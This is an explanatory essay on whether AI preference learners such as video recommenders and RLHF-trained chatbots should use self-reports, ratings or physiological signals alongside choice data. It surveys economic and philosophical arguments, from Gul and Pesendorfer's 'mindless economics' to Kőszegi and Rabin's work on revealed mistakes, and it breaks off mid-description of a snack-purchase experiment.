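# Should systems that learn human preferences use evidence of wellbeing other than choices?

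## Choices, other signals and systems that learn from them

A preference learner is a system that uses data about people to infer what they value, or what would serve them, and then acts on the inference. Examples include the recommender that fills a video feed and a chatbot whose developers tuned it on people's judgements of its answers. Most preference learners learn from behaviour, such as what people clicked, bought, watched or picked. Behaviour is easy to record, but people also complain about things they keep choosing, so some researchers propose adding other evidence, such as satisfaction surveys, ratings, or recordings of heart rate and brain activity. Opinions fall roughly into three groups. Some people want the systems to learn from choices alone, some want to add the other signals as further evidence about what people prefer, and some want to make wellbeing itself the target.

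Someone might open a short-video app one evening, watch for two hours, and say afterwards that it was a waste of time. A recommender that predicts engagement will count the two hours of viewing as a reason to show more of the same, while the complaint is a reason to show less. It is unclear which signal the recommender should follow. The viewer may have enjoyed the videos and feel sheepish about it, or the complaint may be the better guide and the viewing a lapse.

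Viewing time looks like a poor guide to regret. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, followed 21 people for a week and asked them after each of 1,445 social media sessions how much they regretted it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Regret rose only weakly with the session length logged by the phone (a correlation of 0.20), and more strongly with the gap between the time people felt they had spent and the time they had meant to spend (0.48). When the researchers put both into one statistical model, the apparent effect of length fell by half. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and the median session lasted 1.4 minutes. People also reported the gap and the regret in the same short survey, so a bad mood could have raised both answers, and the comparison probably makes the gap look somewhat more predictive than it is.

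Engineers who build video feeds have reached a similar view of watch time. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) treats it as a noisy measure of preference, partly because it depends on the video's length. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that when users saw a video a second time and reported it as unwanted, they had sometimes watched it for longer than the first time, perhaps to make sure of what they were reporting.

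### From choices to a score

Most learners assume that people choose noisily but, on the whole, in favour of what they value more. The usual formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model, also known as the logistic choice model. It gives every option a hidden score, r, and makes the probability of picking A over B depend on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

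If a cooking video has a score of 2 for some viewer and a prank video has a score of 1, the viewer should pick the cooking video about 73% of the time. With equal scores, the probability is 50%, and with a difference of 3, it is about 95%. A learner has the picks but not the scores, so it uses the same formula to search for the scores that would have made the recorded picks most probable. If a viewer picked cooking over pranks on 73 evenings out of 100, the learner would estimate a difference of about 1. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every score changes no prediction.

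Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) set out the standard version of that search in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Every recorded pick carries a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the current scores give it. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 for a pick of cooking and 1.31 for a pick of pranks, so surprising picks have more influence on the scores. A common variant multiplies the scores by a "rationality parameter", β. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that a β of zero describes someone who picks at random, while a very large β describes someone who always picks the better option. The model therefore allows for random mistakes, but not for a person who errs in the same direction every night.

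Usually a neural network computes the score, and it can also score options that nobody has compared. Such a network is a reward model, a learned function that rates outcomes. Engineers then train another system to get high ratings from it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the steps for chatbots, where the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several answers to a prompt. Developers combine the rankings if more than one person judged the same answers, and fit a reward model to the result. They then adjust the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. A feed recommender uses its predictions more simply, by putting the highest-scoring videos at the top.

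The scores depend on the assumed formula as well as on the data. Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips of a fast car. In one, the car heads for a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash; in the other, it escapes the wall with a scrape. If a learner is built to assume that people add up the rewards inside each clip, it will predict that they prefer the car about to crash, because only the scrape has reduced the total reward so far. It will predict that they prefer the escape if it instead assumes that people judge how far the driving fell short of the best available. When the researchers collected real judgements in a simple simulated driving task, the second assumption predicted people's preferences better and led to systems that did more of what people wanted.

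### One choice, several explanations

The viewer's two hours are consistent with either a preference for the videos or a failure of self-control. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps when the guest who emptied it was hoping the bowl would go away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. Their model splits the viewer into an impulsive self and a reflective one. After each video, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, and with probability p the video is tempting enough that the impulsive self keeps watching regardless of what the reflective self wants.

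If q is 0.9 and nothing is tempting, the average session is 10 videos, all of them wanted. If p is also 0.9, the viewer has still had enough after 10 videos on average, but then watches about 9 more before a dull one gives the reflective self a chance to leave. The average session is then 19 videos, close to half of them unwanted. A better feed, with no temptation and a q of about 0.95, would give the same average with every video wanted. A platform that looks only at average session length cannot tell the two feeds apart, even if it wants its users to be happy.

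Habit may also make people's choices differ from what they value. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) discuss an audit of Facebook which found that the main feed ranked posts by friends of another race or religion lower, although users said in surveys that they valued those posts equally. The tool that suggests new friends did not show this pattern. They favour the explanation that people scroll a feed almost automatically but choose friends with more thought. A laboratory experiment in which time pressure increased the bias gives this some support. On their account, more data of the same kind would not help, because it would improve predictions of what people will do without showing what state of mind produced their behaviour.

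Choices also reflect what people believe. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine someone directing a robot towards treasure on a grid. The person wrongly thinks that leaving by the left edge brings the robot back in on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers it to go left. A learning system that is given the true layout, and designed as if the person knew it too, will infer that the person wants the robot at the left edge for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy show how to separate the goal from the mistaken belief, but their method also requires assumptions about how beliefs affect choices.

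The right option may also have been missing. Our viewer might have preferred a feed that stopped after twenty minutes, which the app did not offer. Tan and colleagues, drawing on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, point out that people also adapt their preferences to what is available, so they may eventually stop even saying that they want the missing option.

People make mistakes and also want different things, as Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*. A designer who defers to people's choices does little about the mistakes, while one who steers everyone away from a supposed mistake needs a view of what is good for all of them. Economists have long disagreed about which approach is worse.

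### Why more behaviour does not settle it

No amount of observation can distinguish between these explanations without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which contains the person's goals, and a planner, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and limits. Even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function would be compatible with that behaviour, because it could be paired with a planner that produces the same behaviour regardless of the goals.

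The theorem implies that the viewer's behaviour fits several strange explanations. The viewer might be perfectly rational and want exactly what happened, including every video watched. The viewer might be perfectly anti-rational and choose each video because they hate it. Or the viewer might have no goals and just behave this way. These explanations predict the behaviour as well as the sensible one, which is that the viewer likes some of the videos and is bad at stopping.

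Scientists often break such ties by taking the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the pair, and the absurd pairs came out among the simplest. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour has to contain the information in the behaviour, and an absurd pair needs only a line or two of code beyond that to say that the person wanted exactly what they did. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account probably needs a longer program, because it must specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. For example, an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their results also assume a programming language that was not designed to favour a particular answer.

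A further result holds without the unproved step. If we reverse every goal in the sensible account and reverse the planner to match, the new pair predicts the same behaviour with a program of about the same length. So we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

An assumption about which goals are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, can break the tie. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and they often agree. The logistic model also contains one, that errors are random and people usually choose the better option. The theorem is therefore not an objection to learning from choices under a good assumption.

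Interpreting signals other than choices also requires assumptions. Filling in a survey is behaviour too, and a learner that believes a viewer's complaint about two hours of scrolling assumes that people complain sincerely and judge their own evenings fairly well. Many would find that easier to accept than the assumption that the scrolling reveals two hours' worth of value. Using both choices and other signals is attractive because they rely on different assumptions, so a mistake in one need not be a mistake in the other. How much weight each deserves depends on the observation model, an assumption about how probable each signal is given what the person values.

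### Signals that are not choices

Strictly speaking, choice data are records of what people picked when the pick had consequences for them, such as purchases, clicks and time spent. A non-choice signal is any other evidence about a person's preferences or wellbeing. Most of the non-choice signals that researchers have proposed fall into three groups.

| Family | Examples | Who produces it | When | Voluntary? |
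|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported satisfaction | Regret after scrolling; satisfaction with one's day | The person whose experience it was | Usually afterwards, sometimes during | Yes |
| Stated evaluations | A star rating; a ranking of two chatbot answers | The user, or an outsider such as a paid rater | Before, during or after; the judge need not have tried the option | Yes |
| Bodily and neural responses | Heart rate; skin temperature; error-related potentials | The person's body, through a sensor | During the experience, often within a second | Mostly not |

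A satisfaction report is about the person's own state, whereas a stated evaluation is about an option or outcome. The two can differ, as when someone gives a harrowing film five stars. An error-related potential (ErrP) is a brief change in scalp voltage after a person notices an error, either their own or a machine's. People can decline to answer a survey, or answer it politely or tactically. They have much less control over their pulse or brain responses, so these are harder to fake or withhold.

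Ahmed and colleagues collected usage logs, self-reports and smartwatch readings together, and tried to predict before each phone session whether the person would regret it more than usual. Predictions from phone records alone scored 0.732, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the watch data raised the score to 0.740. An $80 watch worn by 19 people is a weak test of bodily signals in general, but the result is a reason not to assume that a sensor must add information the phone records lack.

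### "Preference data" that record no choice

The line between choices and other signals is less clear than it appears in the table. When a paid rater compares two chatbot answers about a tax problem and picks one, the pick goes into the same logistic formula as a purchase would. But the rater doesn't have the tax problem and will follow neither answer, so the pick is a stated evaluation under the definitions above.

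Raters' comparisons are also narrow. Tan and colleagues call them "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, which assess, say, how well an answer follows the instructions rather than how good it is for the user as a whole. The comparisons need not reflect the rater's own taste either. Coyne quotes the researchers behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, who wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They chose raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them, with a soft cut-off at 75%. In Coyne's terms, these raters extended the designers' judgement. Elsewhere raters serve as evidence about some fact, such as what a community finds offensive, or have a kind of authority as representatives of the public. Raters in these roles are not choosing for themselves as customers do.

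Some ratings may reflect no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. When they analysed existing datasets, they found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that people probably have stable preferences where one answer is plainly better, and are mainly worried about contested, value-laden cases. Ratings are difficult to check afterwards because, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes, the datasets typically record the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice, but not the rater's state.

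Researchers often treat such data as a record of what people value. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% did not define values. They gathered the sample by following citations to four well-known papers, all in or close to the tradition of training on human feedback, so a high figure was to be expected. The finding still means that anyone who wants systems to learn only from choices, in the strict sense, would have to give up much of the data that developers use to train chatbots.

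The thumbs-up button also blurs the line between choices and other signals. Pressing it is an act that platforms log alongside clicks and watch time, but it works as a statement. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) describes it as something YouTube users click to show that they enjoy a video. A user who knows that likes shape the feed may also press it to get more videos like that one, which makes it partly a choice.

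### Three theories of welfare

Whether the viewer's evening went badly depends partly on what makes a person's life go well for that person, which is what "welfare" and "wellbeing" both mean here. Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory of welfare. Hedonists hold that welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of suffering, so the evening was good for the viewer to the extent that it felt good. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants, though many count only informed or considered wants. The viewer wanted the next video but also wanted not to spend the evening that way, so desire theorists have to say which desire counts. Objective-goods theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On this view, two hours of prank videos could be a poor evening even for a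 viewer who enjoyed all of it and had no complaint afterwards.

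## The case for learning from choices alone

The best-known defence of relying on choices alone is an economics paper, *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), by the theorists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. It responded to neuroeconomics, a field that began in the early 2000s when some economists started to study decisions with brain scanners and other tools from neuroscience and psychology. The field's keenest advocates thought the new data would refute standard economic models and replace choice as the measure of welfare. Gul and Pesendorfer rejected both ideas. They made one claim about how to test models and another about what "welfare" means, and a reader can accept either without the other. For example, someone might think brain scans help predict what people will buy, and still want people to judge for themselves what is good for them.

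### Can brain data test a model of choice?

Gul and Pesendorfer start from the premise that economists built their models to explain choices. Pesendorfer illustrates this with risk aversion in *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a set of slides for a talk. Some neuroeconomists trace risk aversion to fear, and fear to the amygdala, a region of the brain. An economist calls people risk averse if, say, they would take a sure $50 over a coin toss for $100, whatever is going on in their heads. If the amygdala turned out to play no part in risk aversion, the economist's statement would still stand, because it describes only what people would choose.

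Gul and Pesendorfer accept that a scan might still suggest a new theory. But in a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), they argue that the scan has no further role after that. Economists can test the new theory on choices if it predicts different ones, and if it doesn't, the change is "vacuous". Pesendorfer's example is a theory in which people feel a loss when they give up something they expected to have. He shows that the version he analyses allows exactly the same choices as a theory that leaves out feelings and merely drops the usual assumption of transitivity (that someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as juice, likes tea at least as much as juice). He concedes that the first theory's inventors would call this irrelevant, since they meant the feelings to be real.

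Camerer's *The case for mindful economics* replies to Gul and Pesendorfer in the handbook that published their essay. He thinks they rule out other data largely by defining economics to exclude it, and that a definition can't be debated. Like them, he wants to predict choices, but he thinks past choices are sometimes not enough to do so. For example, a company with a new kind of gadget has no record of anyone buying it. Theorists can also produce explanations faster than experiments can distinguish between them. Camerer counts about a dozen theories of why people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, and would give more credit to the ones that fit what we know about the brain.

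Camerer also offered a counterexample to Gul and Pesendorfer's claim that neuroeconomists could not point to a single case of reading a choice parameter from a brain scan. He cites a 2005 experiment he ran with Ming Hsu and others. They used volunteers' choices about money to estimate how strongly each one avoided unknown odds, and found that those who avoided them less had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. They then extended the trend to zero activity to predict how patients with damage in that region would choose. The predicted value of the parameter was 0.85, and the patients' own choices later gave 0.82. The match is close, but the researchers needed one group's choices to build the link and another group's choices to check it. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this as a theory that correctly predicted new choices, but the scans still helped the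 researchers predict the patients' choices before seeing them.

Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, took a position between the two camps. Camerer and others had compared their project to economists' earlier work on what happens inside firms, which older models treated as a box that turned labour and capital into output. Bernheim thinks the comparison is misleading. Economists already had reason to study the inside of firms because people trade with and pay each other there, and no such exchange takes place inside a head. He adds that every box contains another, and asks whether good economics would require opening them all the way down to string theory.

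In Bernheim's account of the disagreement, y is a person's choice, x is the ordinary conditions that economists record (prices, taxes, age), and ω is everything they do not observe. An economist wants to know how y varies with x, and treats ω as noise. A neuroeconomist wants to know how conditions produce brain activity, z = Z(x, ω), and how that activity produces a choice, y = Y(z, x, ω). If two accounts of these steps imply the same relation between x and y, someone who wants to know how a sales tax affects spending can ignore the difference. If they imply different relations, the economist can study x and y directly. Bernheim takes this argument seriously but does not find it decisive, because the ordinary data are sometimes missing and rarely come from ideal conditions, so even a rough understanding of the brain might help. He thought that what neuroeconomists had offered so far was too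 vague, and asked them to explain specifically how a measurement could help answer an economic question.

In *Economic Insights from "Neuroeconomic" Data*, Caplin and Dean (2008) adopted the critique as a "litmus test" for their own work. They think anyone who introduces a new kind of data should build a model that makes predictions about those data and explain what the data are for. One of their examples is search. Suppose a shopper takes jam over honey in one shop and honey over jam in the next. Her tastes may have changed, or she may not have noticed the jam in the second shop. Unless we can see what she looked at, the second explanation fits any choices. Caplin and Dean propose recording how her provisional choice changes while she looks. If she picks up the honey and then swaps it for the jam, she knew about the honey, so the swap shows that she prefers the jam. We can now test the model,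 because it implies that her swaps never form a circle. If it passes, it can explain some apparent inconsistencies, such as sticking with the default option, without any change in taste.

Their other example uses data from the brain itself. Many neuroscientists think dopamine signals how much better an event was than the person expected. Caplin and Dean worked out conditions that dopamine measurements must meet if this idea is right. For instance, two prizes that a person fully expected should produce the same dopamine response, even if one is much better than the other.

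The philosopher Daniel Hausman also wrote a methodological assessment for the handbook, *Mindless or mindful economics* (2008). He has long objected to equating preference with choice, because choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice tells us little about how he would rank death against a life with her. Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, makes a similar point about share prices. Prices reflect both investors' attitudes to risk and their expectations, and price data alone cannot show which has changed, though surveys of expectations might. Smith was unconvinced by Gul and Pesendorfer's logic, but ten years on he could not think of many cases in which neuroscience had contributed much to economics.

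### Predicting choices and acting on them

Designers of a recommender that only needs to predict the next click are in much the same position as the economist. If heart-rate data do not improve the prediction, the designers can leave them out.

But the argument about vacuous differences is harder to defend for a preference learner, because it also acts on what it infers. In the model of the impulsive and reflective selves, two feeds produced sessions of the same average length, though in one nearly half the videos were unwanted. Two accounts of a viewer can both fit every click so far and still have different implications for whether to show another prank video. An economist who cares only about the clicks can ignore that difference, but a recommender's designers can't, because the recommender has to choose what to show next.

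Gul and Pesendorfer could reasonably answer that if two accounts recommend different actions, they will usually also predict different responses to some new offer. For example, the platform could offer a feed that pauses after twenty minutes and see who keeps it. Platforms run experiments like this all the time, so it is practical to try offering a choice before buying a sensor. But in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the rival accounts predict the same behavior in every situation, including the response to any offer the platform could make, so no such experiment can tell them apart. The methodological claim therefore gives designers a good way to test many ideas about users, but it does not justify a ban on other evidence.

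### Welfare as what people would choose

The second claim is about welfare. For Gul and Pesendorfer, x is better for someone than y if and only if that person would choose x over y. Pesendorfer calls this a definition, not a theory, so evidence cannot disprove it. A critic can only propose a different definition. On this view, showing that people who choose x would be happier with y does not show that y is better for them.

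Smith replies that using choice as the standard of welfare is a moral position, as using any other standard would be. People's choices cannot show that choice is what matters, and to get from individual choices to the welfare of a society, somebody has to decide how to weigh people against each other, for example by adding up their gains or by looking only at the worst off. One of his readers objected that Gul and Pesendorfer were discussing the welfare of individuals, so the weighing was a separate issue. That seems right, and the weighing does not arise for a learner with a single user. But Smith's first point still holds, so a designer who makes choice the standard needs to defend it as a moral position.

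Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, attacks the definition with a thought experiment. Something inside a black box picks x over y, so by the definition x was better for it. If we then learned that the box contains a machine, most of us would want to take that conclusion back. We could not have detected the machine from its choices, because a person's choices from a finite set of options amount to a finite list, and a programmer can write a machine that looks up the right entry.

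Some people will reply that certain machines might have welfare too. That reply leads to another problem, because Schipper proves that no general procedure can tell, for every possible machine, whether its choices obey a given consistent list of rules, such as the rules that choices must obey to reveal a ranking. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop running. Given any program, we can build a machine that first runs the program and then, if the program stops, starts making choices that obey the rules. The machine obeys the rules exactly when the program stops, so a procedure that could check every machine could also tell whether every program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. Schipper concludes that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can test.

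This theorem is a weaker objection to choice data than it first appears. Schipper shows that a time limit on each choice removes the problem, although theories of choice do not include one. The theorem also applies to procedures that can read the machine's code, so it limits other kinds of data too. The simpler argument about the lookup list seems more damaging to me than it would to a reader who already accepts outside facts, so its practical meaning matters most. A recommender has to distinguish people's accounts from bots', and a good enough bot could copy a person's picks. Even a learner restricted to choices therefore needs some outside evidence about whose choices to count, but not necessarily evidence about how those people feel.

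People who build recommenders don't have to accept Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, but the worry behind it does apply to them. In another passage that Noahpinion quotes, Gul and Pesendorfer call welfare analysis based on neuroeconomics "social activism", because it amounts to telling people to change their preferences or asking someone in authority to intervene on their behalf. An economist who measures happiness usually publishes a paper and leaves any intervention to others, whereas a preference learner intervenes directly, perhaps thousands of times a day and often without the user noticing. The normative claim therefore applies to preference learners better than the methodological one does, if we read it as a claim about who should decide.

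### Why a learner might stick to choices

People have to live with what they choose, so they have more reason to think about a choice than about a survey answer, and less reason to pick an option because it sounds good. Someone who books the wrong holiday has to go on it, whereas ticking the wrong box in a survey about holidays has no such consequence.

Economists attach stakes to questions for this reason. In an experiment that Caplin and Dean were developing, participants look through a set of lotteries and highlight whichever one they currently like best. They can change the highlight as often as they want, but the experimenters record the highlighted lottery as their choice at a random, unannounced moment. Participants who leave the highlight on a lottery they no longer want may therefore end up with it. A platform could similarly ask users which of two feeds they want for the next week,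 and then deliver that feed.

This advantage is smaller when the stakes are small. A swipe takes a second or two, and people may give it less thought than they would give a survey question. A learner restricted to choices should probably give more weight to a cancelled subscription than to a hundred swipes, but how much more depends on its observation model and can't be determined from the choices themselves.

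Relying on choices also lets people judge for themselves what is good for them. Suppose a wristband shows that someone is calm and cheerful while using an app, but they keep closing it. A system that gave enough weight to the wristband data would try to bring them back, while one that learned only from choices would have to conclude that they want to stop. People also choose things that feel bad, such as nursing a dying parent or training for a marathon. They may have reasons that a mood measure would miss, and a system that follows their choices can act in line with those reasons without having to identify them.

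Two arguments from autonomy support learning from choices alone. The first is that people usually know their own tastes and circumstances best, so deferring to them tends to work out well for them. This argument is weaker where people predictably choose badly, as they may when scrolling late at night. The second is that people are entitled to run their own lives, even badly, so evidence that they make mistakes doesn't weaken this argument.

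However, the second argument is not enough to justify learning from choices alone. Respecting a decision means doing what the person decided. A learner that infers a taste for prank videos from someone's swipes is making a prediction, and the viewer never decided to get more pranks. The platform also picks which videos to offer and in what order, so the swipes partly reflect its own decisions. And if a viewer, when asked, chose a feed that relies on their answers to a weekly survey, respect for choice would favour using the survey. Autonomy is a strong reason to let people overrule a learner and decide what evidence it uses, but a much weaker reason to prefer swipes to all other evidence.

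Finally, designers who rely on choices can put off some hard questions about happiness, such as whether a calm evening is better than an exciting one, or whether one user's 7 out of 10 means the same as another's. They still take a side to some extent about what welfare is, because treating choice as the standard fits best with a desire theory, specifically one that counts the desires people act on rather than those they would have on reflection. A hedonist would reject that standard. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, also argue that choices alone cannot reveal which situations make people better off, even if people choose perfectly.

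### Dropping suspect choices

People's choices often conflict, so a system that uses choices to judge what is better for people needs a way to handle the conflicts. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a rule that does not require a theory of what goes on in people's minds. Under their rule, x is better for a person than y if, across all the choices that count, the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, contrasts this approach, in which choices define what is better, with proposals that treat choices as clues to an underlying wellbeing.

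Suppose a viewer can have a feed that stops after twenty minutes, an endless feed, or an endless feed with an advert after every video. The viewer picks the limited feed in the afternoon and the endless one at midnight, and never picks the one with adverts. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the limited feed and the advert-free endless feed are both better than the feed with adverts, but neither is better than the other. The logistic model, by contrast, would put the endless feed ahead of the limited one by about 0.85 if the viewer picked it 70% of the time, and the learner would then serve it every night.

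The rule never produces a circle in which x is better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. If it did, each option would rule out another, and a person offered all three could choose none of them. Since people do choose something from such menus, the result holds even for those whose choices are too inconsistent to fit any ordinary ranking.

The drawback is that the rule often can't rank two options. A single stray choice of y over x stops it from ranking x above y, and click logs are full of stray choices. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let an analyst discard choices that there is good reason to distrust. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left before stepping into the road, although the traffic is coming from the right. The visitor chose to step out, but nobody would conclude that they wanted to be hit by a car. In the viewer's case, the rule favors the limited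 feed if we discard the midnight choices, but it favors the endless feed if we discard the afternoon ones, perhaps because the viewer had forgotten how tiring the evenings are.

### Which choices are mistakes?

The result in the feed example depends entirely on which choices we discard, and the log does not show which ones are mistakes. We might discard a choice because the viewer was tired, had lost track of time, or felt bad about it afterwards, but a record of what the viewer picked doesn't include these facts. Bernheim and Rangel accept this, and would use evidence from psychology and neuroscience to judge whether people noticed, remembered and understood their options. Surveys and sensors would then help to decide which choices to trust, but choices would still determine what is better.

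Someone who wants to do without such evidence can look for mistakes in people's choices about their future options. Gul and Pesendorfer took this approach themselves in a 2001 model of temptation. Their example is a person who wants a vegetarian lunch in the morning but knows that they will crave a hamburger by noon, and so picks a vegetarian restaurant. In standard theory, adding a hamburger to the menu can do no harm, because the diner can ignore it. In their model it can. Each dish x has an ordinary value, u(x), and a temptation value, v(x), and a menu A is worth

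U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max[v(x)]

where each maximum runs over the dishes on the menu. The second term is the strongest temptation available. Let the vegetarian dish have a u of 3 and a v of 0, and the hamburger a u of 1 and a v of 1. The vegetarian restaurant is worth 3. A restaurant that serves both is worth 3 − 1 = 2, because the diner still orders the vegetarian dish but has to resist the hamburger. If the hamburger's v is 4, the diner gives in, and the restaurant that serves both is worth only 5 − 4 = 1. Either way, the person would choose the smaller menu in the morning, and that choice reveals the temptation without a survey or a scan.

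A platform could look for the same pattern by making time limits easy to set and seeing who sets them. Schipper objects that the lunch story convinces us only because we know what cravings are like, and when he retells it about a machine, it sounds absurd. His objection shows where the idea came from, but the platform can still run the test on choices alone. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky raise a more serious problem. In a laboratory experiment and in surveys, they found that methods based on choices, including choices between menus, mismeasure welfare because what people prefer depends on what else they could have chosen. For example, keeping $10 may feel different to someone who could have shared it. They also found that happiness and satisfaction do not fully capture welfare, so their results do not simply favour using evidence other than choices.

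A defender of choices can also decline to look for mistakes in them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2015), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat every departure from rational choice theory as an error and try to reconstruct what the person "really" wanted. They argue that this assumes each of us has a perfectly rational agent inside, which psychology gives little reason to believe. A system designed on this view would keep both feeds within easy reach, let the viewer set and remove limits, and follow the most recent instruction, without judging whether the viewer's afternoon or midnight preferences are the real ones.

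This position is consistent, and it suits people who know their own weaknesses and act on them. It helps people less when they expect every evening to go better than the last. They never set a limit because they see no need for one, so a learner restricted to choices would treat them the same as viewers who are content.

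## The case for using other signals as evidence about preferences

An app could ask viewers at nine o'clock when they expect to put the phone down, then check when they do, to find those who keep misjudging it. Supporters of the middle position want learners to use answers like these. They agree with the defenders of choice that the aim is to give people what they prefer, and they treat a rating or a brain recording only as evidence of those preferences. If a wristband showed that someone was calmer without the app, but on reflection they still wanted it, supporters think the learner should provide it.

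The middle position only makes sense if a preference is more than a pattern of choices. It assumes that people have aims that their choices usually, but not always, serve. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, by contrast, a person's complaint about something they keep choosing has no bearing on their welfare.

### Bets that expose a mistake

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that an economist who understands a person's mistakes can infer that person's preferences from their behaviour. Their main tool is a small bet, which is itself a choice, but they add that economists should also use spoken statements, smiles and brain activity.

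Kőszegi and Rabin give an example in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*. A woman has just watched a fair coin come up heads three times. She can take a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, or one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. She takes the second, even though it pays $102.50 on average and the first pays $105. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake, and when she has seen no flips she takes the better bet. It is much more plausible that she thinks tails is "due", an error known as the gambler's fallacy, than that she has an odd taste for money that arrives when the coin changes sides.

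Now suppose the bets pay in fruit. After three heads, she prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Someone who thought the coin was fair would have no reason to accept less fruit, since both bets offer an even chance of each kind. But if we know that she expects tails, we can infer that she is giving up a piece of fruit for a better chance of oranges, so she must like oranges more. If she puts the chance of tails at 70%, and each extra piece is worth as much to her as the last, an orange must be worth at least about 1.8 apples to her. An economist who assumed that she makes no mistakes could learn nothing about her taste in fruit from this choice.

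The argument works only if she values money equally whichever way the coin lands, which her choices cannot prove. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that every conclusion about welfare needs some assumption of this kind. Suppose someone always shares money when she can. She may enjoy sharing, or she may share out of guilt and wish she had not had the option. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that her choices cannot show which is true, so economists who rely on choices already depend on something else, usually their own sense of what is plausible.

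Their most practical example is about small investors, who often trade so much that the costs take a substantial part of their returns. Some may trade for fun, as other people pay to play golf, while others may wrongly believe that they can beat the market. The trades look the same either way. But investors who bet that the shares they buy will do better than the rest are probably making a mistake, while those who expect no extra return and trade anyway probably like trading. Asking investors what they expect would be cheaper, though some might boast. Caplin and Dean suggest that dopamine measurements could also show what people expected, if the theory that dopamine tracks surprise is right.

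Köszegi and Rabin also apply the method to self-control. Suppose a person bets that she will exercise tonight, always watches television instead, and would rule out television in advance if she could. An activity log would show only that she likes television. Her bet indicates that she did not expect to watch it, and her wish to rule it out suggests that she would rather exercise. The stakes have to be small, because a large bet would give her a reason to exercise. If she might do either on a given night, she could be using even a small bet to motivate herself, and Köszegi and Rabin say they have not solved this problem. Asking her what she expects to do avoids it, but gives her less reason to answer carefully than a bet would.

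Finding a mistake does not always show what the person prefers. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics, and would make that choice now, but asks for them during labour. If she had failed to imagine the pain, her later choice is the better guide to what she wants. If she knew what it would be like and her resolve gave way, the earlier choice may be better. People can misjudge future cravings even after long experience. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a 2002 study by Louis Giordano and others, in which heroin addicts said how much they would pay for a dose of a substitute drug on a set future occasion. Those who had recently had a dose would pay significantly less than those who were craving one. This makes it plausible that the woman failed to imagine the pain, but doesn't show that she did.

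### Predicting purchases from answers

In *Non-Choice Evaluations Predict Behavioral Responses to Changes in Economic Conditions*, Bernheim, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2013) tested whether people's answers about real snacks could predict purchases that the researchers had not yet used. They recruited 365 people at Stanford and showed them 189 snacks, priced at 25 or 75 cents. One group of 30 made real decisions about whether to buy each snack at each price, knowing that one decision, drawn at random, would count. They could eat nothing else during a half-hour wait. Other groups said what they would buy, guessed what others of their own gender would buy, or rated the snacks for qualities such as enjoyment, temptation and healthiness.

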